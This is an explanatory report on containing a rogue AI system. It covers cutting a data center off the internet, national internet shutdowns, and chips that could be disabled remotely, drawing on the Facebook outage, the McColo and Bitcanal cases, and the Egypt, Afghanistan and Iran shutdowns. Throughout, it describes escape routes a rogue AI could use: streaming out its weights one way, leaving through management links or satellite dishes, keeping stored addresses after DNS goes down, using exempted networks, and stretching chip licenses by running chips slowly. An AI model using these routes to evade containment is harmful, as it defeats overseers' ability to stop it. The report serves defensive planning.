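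A company that runs its own network on the internet holds one or more blocks of addresses. Its network is called an autonomous system and has a single routing policy and an identifying number. The company's routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce its address blocks to neighboring networks, which pass the announcements on to their own neighbors. Without these announcements, other networks can't find the company's machines (Martinho and Strickx, *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*).

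If two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smaller block. An operator that withdraws the announcement for the smaller block but keeps the one for the larger block may therefore reroute traffic without stopping it.

| Connection | What the site can reach through it | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | The whole internet | The site or the transit provider |
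| Peering at an internet exchange | The peer's network and its customers | The site, the peer or the exchange operator |
| Private interconnection (a dedicated link to one peer) | The peer's network and its customers | The site, the peer or whoever runs the cable |
| Private backbone | The owner's other sites, and everything they can reach | The owner |
| Management link | Routers and servers, for repairs | The site or the telecom company that supplies the line |

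The largest cloud companies barely need transit. In *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet*, Arnold, He and colleagues (2020) traced routes from machines rented inside the big clouds to the rest of the internet. They found 7,757 neighboring networks for Google, 3,580 for Microsoft and 1,389 for Amazon. Each company could potentially reach at least 76% of the world's networks without going through any large transit provider. If those providers all dropped Google, most of its connections would still work.

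An outsider would also struggle to list the connections. Public records of BGP announcements showed only 818 of Google's neighbors, because a peering link is usually visible only to the two networks that share it and their customers. A government would need the company's help to get the full list.

Private backbones add network paths that no transit provider or internet exchange can shut off. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater AI data centers as directly connected to each other. Microsoft says it added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year, extending the reach of its AI network.

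Traffic can also switch between a backbone and the public internet. Microsoft's Azure cloud carries traffic between its machines and their users over the backbone by default, but customers can choose cheaper public routes. *Saving Private WAN* (2024), a study of Microsoft's conferencing traffic, concludes that the public routes could also serve as a fallback, for instance when someone cuts a fiber. This fallback would also help a rogue AI system stay connected if only some of the data center's links were cut.

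### Isolation by the operator

The operator can start by withdrawing the routes it announces for the site's blocks of IP addresses. The site's routers send a BGP withdrawal message to neighboring routers, which pass it on. Machines elsewhere then have no route to the site.

However, the site's own routers still have routes to other networks, so packets can leave. Most internet software can't work in one direction only, because it waits for the other end to answer before sending much data, but a program can be written to send without waiting. An agent with a willing receiver outside could stream out a model's weights this way, repeating some of the data to make up for lost packets. It might also find an address the operator had overlooked, such as one that a transit provider owns and still announces.

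Shutting down the BGP sessions removes routes in both directions. The site's routers lose their routes to the outside unless they also have a static default route, which works without BGP.

Closing the ports is more thorough. Staff switch off the routers' outside connections or unplug the fibers, which stops all traffic on those links at once. An agent that had taken over the routers could switch the connections back on, but it couldn't plug in a cable. Fibers enter a building at only a few points, so on-site staff could disconnect them all without contacting the networks at the other end.

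Management links may survive all of this because operators install them to work when the main network fails. Someone may also have left a satellite dish or a mobile modem connected. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, which would be ordinary for a small satellite dish, sending Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take

12,480,000 megabits ÷ 20 megabits per second = 624,000 seconds,

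or about a week. Responders worried about copying therefore have some time to find a slow link. But a model that directs agents elsewhere sends them short pieces of text, and even a very slow link can carry those.

### How long a withdrawal takes to spread

BGP route withdrawals spread more slowly than announcements. In *The Shape of a BGP Update*, Asturiano timed both in February 2011, using a test block of IP addresses and 90 networks that shared their routing data. All 90 had a route to the block 38 seconds after the announcement. One minute after the withdrawal, 80% still had a route. The share dropped from 60% to 20% at around 90 seconds and fell below 10% after about two minutes.

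The delay comes from a process called path hunting, which normally keeps the internet working. A router that receives a withdrawal can't tell whether the block has gone for good or a neighbor has just lost its link. It looks for another path and announces whatever it finds, even though that path may also be out of date. The block disappears only when routers run out of alternative paths.

Routes withdrawn from a well-connected network can take longer to disappear because there are more alternative paths to hunt through. In October 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, withdrew test address blocks from its own well-connected network. Most large networks took about six minutes to drop the old route, according to Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025), and the company has seen other cases last more than ten. When it withdrew a route from a less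 connected network, the old route lasted only about 20 seconds. In these tests, Cloudflare left a larger covering block in place, which it believes makes stuck routes more likely.

Some routes last far longer because a router fails to process the withdrawal or pass it on. In *A First Look into Long-lived BGP Zombies*, Xygkou, Chariton and colleagues (2025) announced and withdrew a new test block every 15 minutes for 18 days in June 2024. Excluding three unreliable routers, they found that 6.6% of the blocks still had a route somewhere after 90 minutes and about 2% after three hours. One block's route disappeared and came back twice, lasting about eight and a half months in all.

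Routes still get stuck after they are withdrawn. *Hunting stuck routes with the BGP Clock* (Chariton, 2026) reports evidence of this hundreds of times a day. A stuck route does little harm in a small network, but *BGP Stuck Routes Operational Experience Survey* (Nussbacher, 2026) describes one that remained in the network of Lumen, a major American transit provider, 30 minutes after its withdrawal.

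Other networks that hold a stuck route keep sending packets toward the site. Some packets loop, but others may arrive if the links are still open. Closing the ports blocks them all, whatever the routing tables contain, so an operator can isolate a site this way within seconds. An operator that only withdraws its announcements should wait at least ten minutes and then check that the site is isolated.

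### Facebook's accidental isolation

On October 4, 2021, Facebook disconnected all its data centers by mistake. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the spare capacity of the company's backbone took down every connection in it, according to Facebook (2021). Software that audits such commands should have blocked this one, but it had a bug.

The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers withdraw their own BGP announcements if they can't reach the data centers, since that usually means their connection is faulty. During this outage, all of them withdrew their announcements. Martinho and Strickx, who work at Cloudflare, saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com worked again at 21:20, five hours and 40 minutes later.

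Some of Facebook's address blocks stayed in global routing tables, including a large one that contained a smaller block the company had withdrawn. Ordinary users were still cut off because their apps use DNS to look up Facebook by name. An AI agent could store numerical addresses and skip the lookup, so disabling DNS would not isolate it. Facebook's data centers were isolated because they had lost their connection to the company's backbone, which nobody outside the company could have cut with a command.

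Facebook's engineers also had trouble getting in. Their normal network access and their separate emergency access were both down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their internal tools. The company sent people to the data centers, where strict security slowed them down and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

An operator isolating a rogue AI could lock itself out in the same way, and might then be unable to shut down the servers remotely. It could avoid this by getting staff into the building first or by keeping a management link open. The AI could also escape through that link, so the link would be safer if it reached only the power controls.

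The machines in Facebook's data centers apparently stayed on. Power use at individual sites reportedly fell by tens of megawatts, as one would expect from servers with no users. Facebook restored traffic gradually because a sudden jump in demand could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. An isolated AI system's power use might not fall as much, since the system could continue any work stored inside the building.

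### Isolation by outsiders

If the operator refuses to act or has lost control of its routers, the companies that connect the site to the internet can act instead. A transit provider can stop carrying the site's traffic. A peer can end its connection to the site (de-peering), and an exchange operator can close the port that connects the site to everyone at the exchange. These companies can usually do this on their own equipment without entering the site.

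A network with no direct connection to the site can instead reject the site's route announcements or discard its packets. This filtering protects only that network and its customers.

Black-holing means discarding all traffic to a particular address. Smith's *Remotely Triggered Black Hole* describes how a network operator can use its entire backbone to do this, and King's *BLACKHOLE Community* (2016) documents a standard tag for asking a neighboring network to do the same. Engineers developed these methods to protect networks from floods of junk traffic, so the request normally comes from the victim's side and stops packets going to the address. Kumari and McPherson's *Remote Triggered Black Hole Filtering with Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding (uRPF)* (2009) describes a way to filter by the sender's address too, which could stop packets coming from a rogue system.

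Black-holing could block one server and leave the rest of the building online, which makes it much more precise than withdrawing transit. But it works only in the networks that apply it, and an agent could get around it by changing its address or moving to another machine.

#### McColo, 2008

The closest precedent for isolating an AI system that directs agents elsewhere is the disconnection of McColo, a California company that rented out servers. Some of its customers used them to control botnets, large groups of hijacked computers that sent spam. On November 11, 2008, McColo's two transit providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, withdrew service after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. According to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), this cut off the control systems of six major botnets. The hijacked computers kept running in homes and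 offices around the world but no longer received commands.

Spam fell immediately. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and publishes blocklists, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts, according to its *Another one bytes the dust*. Other organizations reported falls of 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from organizations that counted only the messages that got past blocklists.

McColo came back online on Saturday, November 15, through a bandwidth reseller that connected it to the Swedish carrier Telia in San Jose, where McColo had its servers. Spamhaus assumed the reseller had not heard the news. *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control*, a Slashdot summary of press reports, says the connection lasted about 12 hours and that McColo sent as much as 15 megabytes a second to servers in Russia. Spamhaus says the connection lasted no more than a few hours. Computers in one botnet,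 Rustock, received the address of a new controller in Russia. Kuenzler (2008), in *McColo*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, records that Telia had cut McColo off again by the next day.

Even at full speed for the whole 12 hours, McColo could have sent only

15 megabytes per second × 43,200 seconds = 648,000 megabytes,

or about 650 gigabytes. That is less than half the size of Kimi K3's weights, though a modern data center's links are far faster. McColo's customers didn't need to move anything so large. They needed only to give their botnets a new address, and *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had returned to its earlier volume.

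The cut itself needed only two companies, but persuading them took much longer. Spamhaus and others had been complaining about McColo for several years.

#### Bitcanal, 2018

Bitcanal, a Portuguese company, announced address blocks that belonged to other organizations. On June 25, 2018, the security researcher Ronald Guilmette wrote to a network operators' mailing list to ask why transit providers still carried its traffic, according to APNIC's *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018). The transit provider GTT disconnected Bitcanal, leaving Cogent as its only visible route to the internet. When that route disappeared too, Bitcanal connected through another carrier, BICS, for a few days. Paseka (2018) tracked these changes in *AS3266* and noticed that Bitcanal's addresses had also stopped responding at two internet exchanges, LINX and FranceIX.

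Bitcanal lost its last transit provider on July 10, 15 days after Guilmette's message, according to Krebs on Security (2018). The German exchange operator DE-CIX had expelled Bitcanal the year before, according to The Register's *BGP hijacker booted off the Internet's backbone* (2018), but this had little effect while others kept carrying its traffic.

#### Cogent and Lumen in Russia, 2022

Cogent, one of the largest transit providers, decided to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. On March 3, 2022, it told its customers there that their service would end at 5 pm GMT the next day. Two large customers, VEON and TTK, lost their connections to Cogent at 5:05 pm (Madory, 2022, *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*).

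Two others, Rostelecom and Megafon, were still using Cogent on March 7. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, saw Rostelecom announcing routes to Cogent as late as March 8. Responders should therefore check routing tables to see whether each company that agreed to cut a connection has done so.

Rostelecom also bought transit from at least four other companies, including Vodafone and Lumen, so losing Cogent would not have disconnected it. Lumen at first stopped selling new services in Russia and ended an agreement with one Russian financial institution, but it kept its large telecom customers there. Madory pointed out that Lumen might be carrying more traffic because Cogent had left. On March 8, Lumen said it would stop routing traffic for organizations based in Russia, according to Krebs on Security (2022).

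After that, the number of connections removed varied by carrier. LACNIC's *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* counts eight removed at Cogent and seven at Lumen between February 1 and March 19. The European carrier Arelion removed 13 but added six. Transit contracts typically run for a year, so some providers may have been waiting for theirs to expire.

Cogent also planned to switch off the equipment that Russian customers kept in its data centers. A company that sells both transit and server space can halt a system as well as isolate it if the system is in one of the company's buildings.

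### A site with two transit providers, forty peers and a backbone

Suppose a data center buys transit from two providers, connects to 40 peers through one port at an internet exchange, and has a link to its owner's private backbone. It also has a management line and a satellite dish.

| Cut | What the site can still reach |
|---|---|
| The first transit provider withdraws | Everything; traffic moves to the other connections |
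| The second transit provider withdraws | The 40 peers and their customers directly, and everything else through the backbone |
| The exchange closes the port | Everything, through the backbone and the owner's connections at other sites |
| The owner cuts the backbone link | Whatever the management line and satellite dish connect to |
| Staff disconnect the management line and satellite dish | Nothing outside the building |

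The table covers the case where the owner lets the site's traffic use the owner's connections elsewhere. The site could then still reach the whole internet, perhaps more slowly, even if the outside companies made all of their cuts. Without the owner's cooperation, responders would have to sever the backbone fiber or persuade thousands of networks to disconnect from the owner entirely.

A similar site without a backbone would be much easier to isolate. Once the two transit providers and the exchange had disconnected it, only the management line and the dish would remain. If the exchange refused to close the port, all 40 peers would have to stop peering with the site instead.

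The number of companies matters because responders need all of them. Suppose ten outside parties must act, and each does so within an hour with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. With only three parties, such as the two transit providers and the exchange, it would be 73%. With the two transit providers and 40 separate peers, it would be about 1%. To get all ten to act nine times out of ten, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

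Real companies don't decide independently. The chance that all ten act could be close to 90% if they would all act on the same trusted warning and ignore anything less, but well below 35% if each waits to see what the others do. Responders could improve the odds by agreeing with the companies in advance on whom to call and what evidence would be enough. Even then, an uninformed company might sell the site a new connection, as McColo's reseller did, so other transit sellers would need the warning too.

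The calculation also treats every missed path as a complete failure, in line with Colgan and colleagues' warning that any missed path is a problem. But some misses are worse than others, because a remaining transit provider connects the site to the whole internet, while a remaining peer may connect it to only one company's network. Responders who can't reach everyone at once should therefore start with the owner of the backbone and the transit providers.

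### What continues behind the cut

Cutting all of a data center's outside network connections stops an AI system there from attacking anyone outside the site, renting more machines or copying its weights elsewhere. Agents running elsewhere lose access to any model they depend on inside the site, much as the botnets lost their controllers. A training run spread across two sites would probably stall, because its machines have to keep exchanging results.

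A model and its agents can keep working together after a data center is cut off from the internet if both are inside it. They can still use any server, stored file or building control they can reach there, and may spread to more machines in the building. If other companies rent space there, their equipment could be at risk, and cutting off the whole site would take their services offline. Isolating only the affected customer's connections would spare the other companies, provided that customer had no path through a neighbor's equipment.

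Isolation also does not stop copies of the AI system that left the data center before the connection was cut, or software the system had already installed on other people's computers. That software may keep following its last instructions or, if its makers planned for a lost connection, try to connect to a new controller.

An operator can reconnect the data center by reopening the ports and announcing its addresses again, and most of the internet will have a route to it within a minute. If the model is still running, it can then resume what it was doing, so staff should halt the machines or establish that they are safe before reconnecting.

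## Shutting down networks across a country or the world

Isolating a data center works only if responders know which one to isolate. If nobody can find an AI system, or it has copied itself to machines in many places, responders could still try to cut connections across a country or the whole internet. No government seems to have tried this against an AI system, but several have taken their own countries offline for other reasons, and researchers abroad measured what happened.

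### Three ways to disrupt the global internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines whether the United States, acting alone and at short notice, could shut down the internet. Vermeer assumes that an AI system poses a catastrophic threat and has spread around the world or soon will. He considers three targets.

| Target | Who would have to act | What would still work |
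|---|---|---|
| Routes between networks | Nearly all the largest backbone companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Direct links between other networks |
| The domain name system (DNS) | 12 organizations, nine of them with headquarters in US territory | Stored lookups, for about a day, and numerical addresses |
| Exchange points and submarine cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links, satellites and networks within each country |

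The largest backbone companies, called Tier 1 networks, can reach the whole internet without paying anyone for transit. If they all withdrew their routes at once, Vermeer expects that nearly all of the internet would become unreachable. He doubts that one government could force them all to do so, and points out that nobody publishes a full list of them. Other networks' monitoring systems would also detect the withdrawals and might reverse or filter them.

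Even a complete withdrawal might not isolate the largest cloud companies, which barely need transit. A model running at Google might still reach much of the internet while a hospital that buys all its transit from one company lost its connection.

Another way to disrupt routing is to revoke the certificates behind BGPSec, a scheme for signing route announcements. Networks that use the scheme would then reject announcements from companies whose certificates had been revoked. Because the certificates depend on only five regional registries, this would require cooperation from far fewer organizations. But few networks use BGPSec. In a 2022 survey of companies in a routing security program, only 15% had even reviewed or tested an early version.

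Vermeer thinks the DNS might be an easier target. To find example.com, a lookup server first queries a root server for the location of the .com servers, then queries one of those about example.com. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. The three organizations based outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries.

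If the root servers went down, most lookups would continue for a while. A lookup server that has stored the addresses of the .com servers doesn't query the root servers for them again until the stored answer expires, and many administrators keep their own copy of the root file. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after a day. An AI agent could use that day to save the numerical addresses it needed, if it hadn't already. Shutting down the root servers would therefore disrupt people much more than a well-prepared AI system.

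Cutting physical connections would be harder to get around, but Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. He thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time to stop a rogue AI, but that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. The largest exchanges include ones in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, so the United States would need help from other countries or would have to attack sites on their territory.

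### How Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran went offline

*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) describes the complete internet shutdown that Egypt's government ordered on January 27, 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The main internet providers went down one after another, about three minutes apart, according to Scientific American. The monitoring company Renesys took the staggered timing as a sign that each provider had received a phone call.

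The Egyptian providers began withdrawing their routes at about 22:12 GMT, and by 23:30 only 176 of Egypt's address blocks were still visible from abroad. The routes started to return five and a half days later, on the morning of February 2, and more than 2,500 blocks were back within 27 minutes. This timeline comes from Lantern, a site that summarizes research on censorship, which drew on an earlier version of the Dainotti study.

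Afghanistan's Taliban government cut the whole country off from the internet on September 29, 2025, after banning fiber-optic internet in several provinces to "prevent immorality". Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, counted the groups of 256 addresses that Afghan networks were announcing. The number fell from 604 to 197 in the first 20 minutes and kept falling for another 90 minutes. Traffic from Kabul dropped about half an hour later than traffic from the other regions. The shutdown also took down telephone service, according to Madory (2025), in *Afghanistan Downs Internet to "Prevent Immorality"*. Cloudflare (2025) recorded service returning on October 1, about 47 hours after the shutdown began.

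Iran used a different method in its two shutdowns of 2026. The first began on January 8, during mass protests. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, found that traffic started to drop at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. Iran's state telecom company withdrew its routes for IPv6, the newer address system, which carried less than 1% of the traffic. It left most of the older IPv4 routes in place but discarded the packets at the country's international gateway.

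This method let the government choose who stayed online. Because Iran's routes were still in place, the gateway could let approved users' packets through and drop everyone else's. If Iran had withdrawn all its routes, as Egypt did, nobody outside could have reached any Iranian network.

A national shutdown can be hard to check from outside. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80% to 88% of Iran's allocated IPv4 address blocks remained in global routing tables during both shutdowns it studied, about the same as in normal times. Scans also gave misleading counts of machines online, because equipment at the gateway sent false replies on behalf of millions of addresses. After each shutdown, Iran seemed to have 3.6 times as many machines online as before. Responders checking whether they had isolated a country would need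 to test whether real services answered.

The second shutdown started on February 28, within hours of the first US and Israeli airstrikes. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic fall to well under 1% of earlier levels and stay very low until May 26, 87 days later. Probes from five cities around the world then showed about 430 address blocks becoming reachable within 18 hours, which suggests that one central authority restored the connections. Traffic that day still reached only 40% of the year's earlier peak.

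### What got through

All three countries kept a few connections to the outside world. In Egypt, 1% of test probes received an answer, compared with 16% to 17% on a normal day. According to Lantern, the networks that stayed connected included ones serving the stock exchange and two national banks, and these stayed up until January 31. In Afghanistan, a few mobile networks still announced a few address blocks through Pakistan and a US company. *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025), by the Georgia Tech monitoring project IODA, put the response to the project's probes at under 5%.

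Iran's exceptions were more deliberate. In January, the authorities restored access to government websites, financial institutions, shopping services and some health and education platforms, according to Filterwatch (2026), a digital rights project. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports that by the seventh week of the second shutdown, state-backed phone companies were selling SIM cards with unfiltered international access to a limited group. *Internet and Airstrikes*, also by Madory, reports that some people with approved access shared it and the government tried to stop them.

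Exceptions like these could protect hospitals and banks during an AI emergency, but an AI system could get around the shutdown by breaking into an approved network or using an approved user's credentials. A government would have more networks to defend and monitor with each organization it exempted.

Some Iranian services stayed online without an exemption because their traffic didn't go through the state gateway. ArvanCloud, an Iranian company that delivers web content, received about 98% of its connections through sites abroad. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also found that five of the 15 address blocks belonging to SabaIdea, a video company, connected through a British-based network. Iranians had also smuggled in Starlink satellite terminals, which the government tried to jam in some cities. An AI system that rented servers abroad or reached a satellite terminal could also get around a national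 gateway.

During Egypt's shutdown, Labovitz (2011) reported in *Re*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, that traffic across the providers he monitored had dropped to "a handful of megabits". At 5 megabits per second, copying Kimi K3's weights would take about 29 days, but the same connection could carry more than 100 messages of 5,000 characters every second. A national shutdown that stopped 99% of traffic could therefore greatly slow the copying of a large model while barely affecting an AI system that only needed to send instructions to its agents.

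This also weakens the case for attacking the biggest exchanges and cables. Their share of traffic is a good guide to how much losing them would slow large transfers, but not to whether small messages could take another route.

### Few gateways or many

A government can easily cut off its country if nearly all foreign traffic passes through a few places it controls. Egypt's submarine cable connections all ended at one building, the Ramses Exchange, which the state telecom company owned. Egypt's shutdown required no new technology, and Lantern cites a study that concluded it was easy because so few parties, all under state control, handled international connections.

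Iran has two international gateways. The state telecom company runs one, which carries the vast majority of traffic, and a research institute runs the other, mainly for universities. The authorities could treat them separately, and universities got service back for several hours on January 9. Afghanistan's traffic runs largely over a few fiber backbones, so disabling them had a large effect.

The United States has many more connections, and private companies own them. Vermeer thinks the government might be able to isolate the country by compelling every Tier 1 provider based there to withdraw its routes. But Google alone connects directly to thousands of other networks, and large technology companies also own private submarine cables. The government would need those companies to act too, along with satellite operators and foreign carriers with equipment in the country.

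If each party independently has a 90% chance of acting in time, as in the data center example, two gateways will both act 81% of the time, but 50 companies will all act only about 0.5% of the time. Iran's odds were probably better than 81% because the government controlled both gateways and had practiced. Its 2019 shutdown relied partly on withdrawing routes, but by June 2025 the government could block traffic nationwide without withdrawing them.

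Cutting the United States off from other countries would leave its very large domestic network running. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and those machines could still communicate with one another. To separate them, responders would have to break up the domestic network, which American hospitals and banks depend on.

A country could make itself easier to disconnect by routing its foreign traffic through fewer gateways, but this would also give its government a powerful means of censorship. Iran used its gateways to cut off about 90 million people during a violent crackdown on protesters. Madory argues that measures that make a shutdown less damaging to the authorities, such as a separate domestic network, make future shutdowns more likely. A government that prepared for an AI emergency by building exceptions for hospitals and banks would also make shutdowns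 less damaging to itself.

### What a shutdown would gain and what it would cost

A shutdown would mainly help by stopping an AI system from copying itself to new countries while people look for it. How much it helps depends on how quickly the network goes down. Iran needed two and a quarter hours to stop nearly all its traffic. At 10 gigabits per second, Kimi K3's weights take about 21 minutes to copy, so an AI system that stayed connected until the end could send out six copies in that time. It could send more while officials decided whether to order the shutdown, which might take hours. A shutdown might still be useful if it prevented hundreds more copies.

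A shutdown could also cut the copies off from one another and from any agents they direct, as disconnecting McColo cut botnets off from their controllers. But each copy would keep running on its own machine, so responders would need to find and stop the copies before restoring the network.

Finding every version of an AI model during a shutdown could take a long time. OpenAI was still finding versions of its research model ten days after it began stopping the tests in July 2026, even though it was searching its own systems and had working networks. Egypt's network shutdown lasted only five and a half days. Iran's second shutdown lasted 87 days, but with a growing list of exceptions.

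People would start to suffer much sooner. *Out of reach* (2025), by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), draws on interviews with 111 people about the September shutdowns there. In Laghman province, a pregnant woman with severe bleeding needed a larger hospital, but the ambulance had broken down and staff couldn't phone for another. They waited hours while a messenger traveled to the provincial capital, and her baby died. A health worker in Zabul said that three children died because the hospital couldn't reach relatives who might have fetched blood. A doctor in Badghis said that five malnourished children died on a night when the hospital was short of staff and couldn't call in doctors.

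These are individual accounts, and nobody has established how many people the shutdown killed. Much of the harm came from losing phone service along with the internet. A shutdown that left phone service working would probably be less dangerous, but calls often travel over the same fiber and equipment as internet traffic.

Payments stopped too. Some patients couldn't withdraw cash or receive money from relatives to pay for treatment, and a nurse couldn't buy medicine. The UN's humanitarian coordinator said the shutdown had cut off remittances from abroad (UN News, 2025). Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2025) cited media reports that flights to and from Kabul had been canceled. Iran's communications minister estimated that the blackout that began there in January cost $35.7 million a day, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 Internet blackout in Iran*. A worldwide shutdown would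 be far more expensive, and no country could bring in help or money from a place that still had service.

Responders would lose many of their tools in a shutdown. Afghan police had to use high-frequency radio and send messengers on motorcycles. In an AI emergency, engineers might also need the internet to compare evidence, send security updates to vulnerable machines and shut down servers remotely. Vermeer similarly points out that after a global shutdown, people would have to coordinate the removal of the AI without the internet.

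The public would also lose its usual sources of news. Afghans told UNAMA of rumors that American forces had landed or there had been a coup, and many people stayed at home. Dainotti and colleagues think Egypt's shutdown may have brought more people onto the streets. A government trying to explain an AI emergency would need broadcasts that did not depend on the networks it had cut.

One of the hardest choices would be whether to cut only the links abroad or the domestic network as well. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how Iran initially cut both. During a second shutdown, ordinary Iranians could still use a degraded domestic network. Keeping such a network running would allow some hospitals and banks to work, but would also let an AI system move among machines inside the country.

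A national shutdown makes most sense against a system that is spreading quickly, needs to move large files and has not yet reached many countries, and much less sense against one that is already widespread or can work with short messages. If responders know which data centers are involved, isolating those sites would do far less harm. Vermeer recommends that governments and companies plan together before a crisis so that they can coordinate local or national action instead of relying on one country to try to shut down the whole internet. The Afghan deaths happened during a 48-hour shutdown, so those plans would have to cover emergency calls and hospital communications even for a shutdown meant to last only a day or two.

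## Chips that could be disabled remotely

Every method so far requires responders to find something outside the chip, such as an account, a breaker or a cable. Some researchers want to build a way to stop an AI system into the chip itself. The chip would work only while it had an unexpired permission, so an authority could stop it by refusing to renew the permission, even if nobody knew where the chip was. As far as outsiders can tell, no AI chip on sale works this way.

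### Four features that are easy to confuse

Arguments about "kill switches" in chips often mix up four features. Only the last two in this table can stop a chip.

| Feature | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Gives evidence of roughly where a chip is | NVIDIA offers it as software that the operator installs |
| Usage reporting | Shows how busy a chip is, and its power use and temperature | Part of the same NVIDIA software |
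| Expiring operating license | Stops or slows a chip unless an issuer keeps renewing its permission | Proposal |
| Remote-off command | Stops a chip when somebody sends it a message | NVIDIA says its chips have no kill switch |

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a random challenge and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. If the reply takes one millisecond, the chip can be no farther away than

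300,000 kilometers per second × 0.001 seconds ÷ 2 = 150 kilometers.

Timing a chip's replies to several servers narrows the area where it could be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Georgetown University estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In Northern Virginia, a circle that size contains dozens of data centers. The check also can't show who is using the chip, such as a customer renting it remotely. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location.

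NVIDIA's software is called Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a small program that sends readings from its servers to an NVIDIA portal. NVIDIA introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional service. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (specialist AI clouds) outside the United States, so that customers could verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

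The software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. If all of them were Blackwell chips, they would make up a little over 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

In an emergency, usage reports could help responders check whether an operator that promised to shut down had done so. They would be less useful for finding a rogue system, because a busy chip looks much the same whichever model it is running. An agent with administrator access might also remove the reporting program. Signed reports are harder to fake, but according to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA supports them only on its two newest generations of chips.

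### How an operating license would work

A remote-off command has to reach the chip, and the owner can prevent that by unplugging a cable. An expiring license reverses the problem, since the chip stops if it hears nothing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design:

1. The manufacturer builds the issuer's public key into the chip. This key can check a signature but can't create one. The issuer keeps the matching private key.
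2. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the owner passes it to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same license twice. The issuer also has to tell chips apart to approve some and refuse others. NVIDIA's H100 already has keys that the manufacturer fused into it, according to RAND research that Ansari summarizes, and these could identify each chip.

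A counter like this one measures computation rather than time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise describes a license as a temporary password for a set amount of computation. That suits a training run, which keeps its chips busy. But if a license covers 14 days of full use, a rogue system could make it last 140 days by running its chips at a tenth of their capacity. Having the license expire by a clock would prevent this, as long as the owner couldn't stop the clock or set it back.

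The allowance in Petrie's design also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. This would make an ordinary power cut much more useful in an emergency, because nobody could restart the model afterward without the license issuer's approval. Cutting a data center's network connection would have a similar effect. The chips inside would use up their allowance unless somebody carried new licenses into the building, which Petrie suggests as a backup for honest owners whose connection has failed.

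Designs differ on what should happen at expiry. In Petrie's, the chip stops working. A RAND scheme that Ansari describes would cut the chip's performance to 1% of normal. Ansari compares this scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that turns on processor features for customers who pay. If the issuer refused a renewal by mistake, slowing the chip would do less damage than stopping it, because the operator could still save its work.

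Shutting down a rogue AI's chips completely is safer than slowing them. If a limit slowed all computation equally, by a factor of 100, a model that normally wrote 50 words a second would write one every two seconds. That would ruin a training run, but the model could still send instructions to agents elsewhere.

The owner might also try to alter the chip physically. Petrie's answer is to scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across it, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most

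10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. One copy of a trillion-parameter model needs only eight, and a well-equipped group might unlock that many by hand. An AI agent would need people's help to edit a circuit, though.

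### From the 2024 proposal to later designs

The idea gained attention in January 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licenses for AI chips in data centers. CNAS argued that these licenses would not require secret monitoring or back doors. According to Axios, versions of the technology already existed, but CNAS thought they needed hardening against sophisticated attacks.

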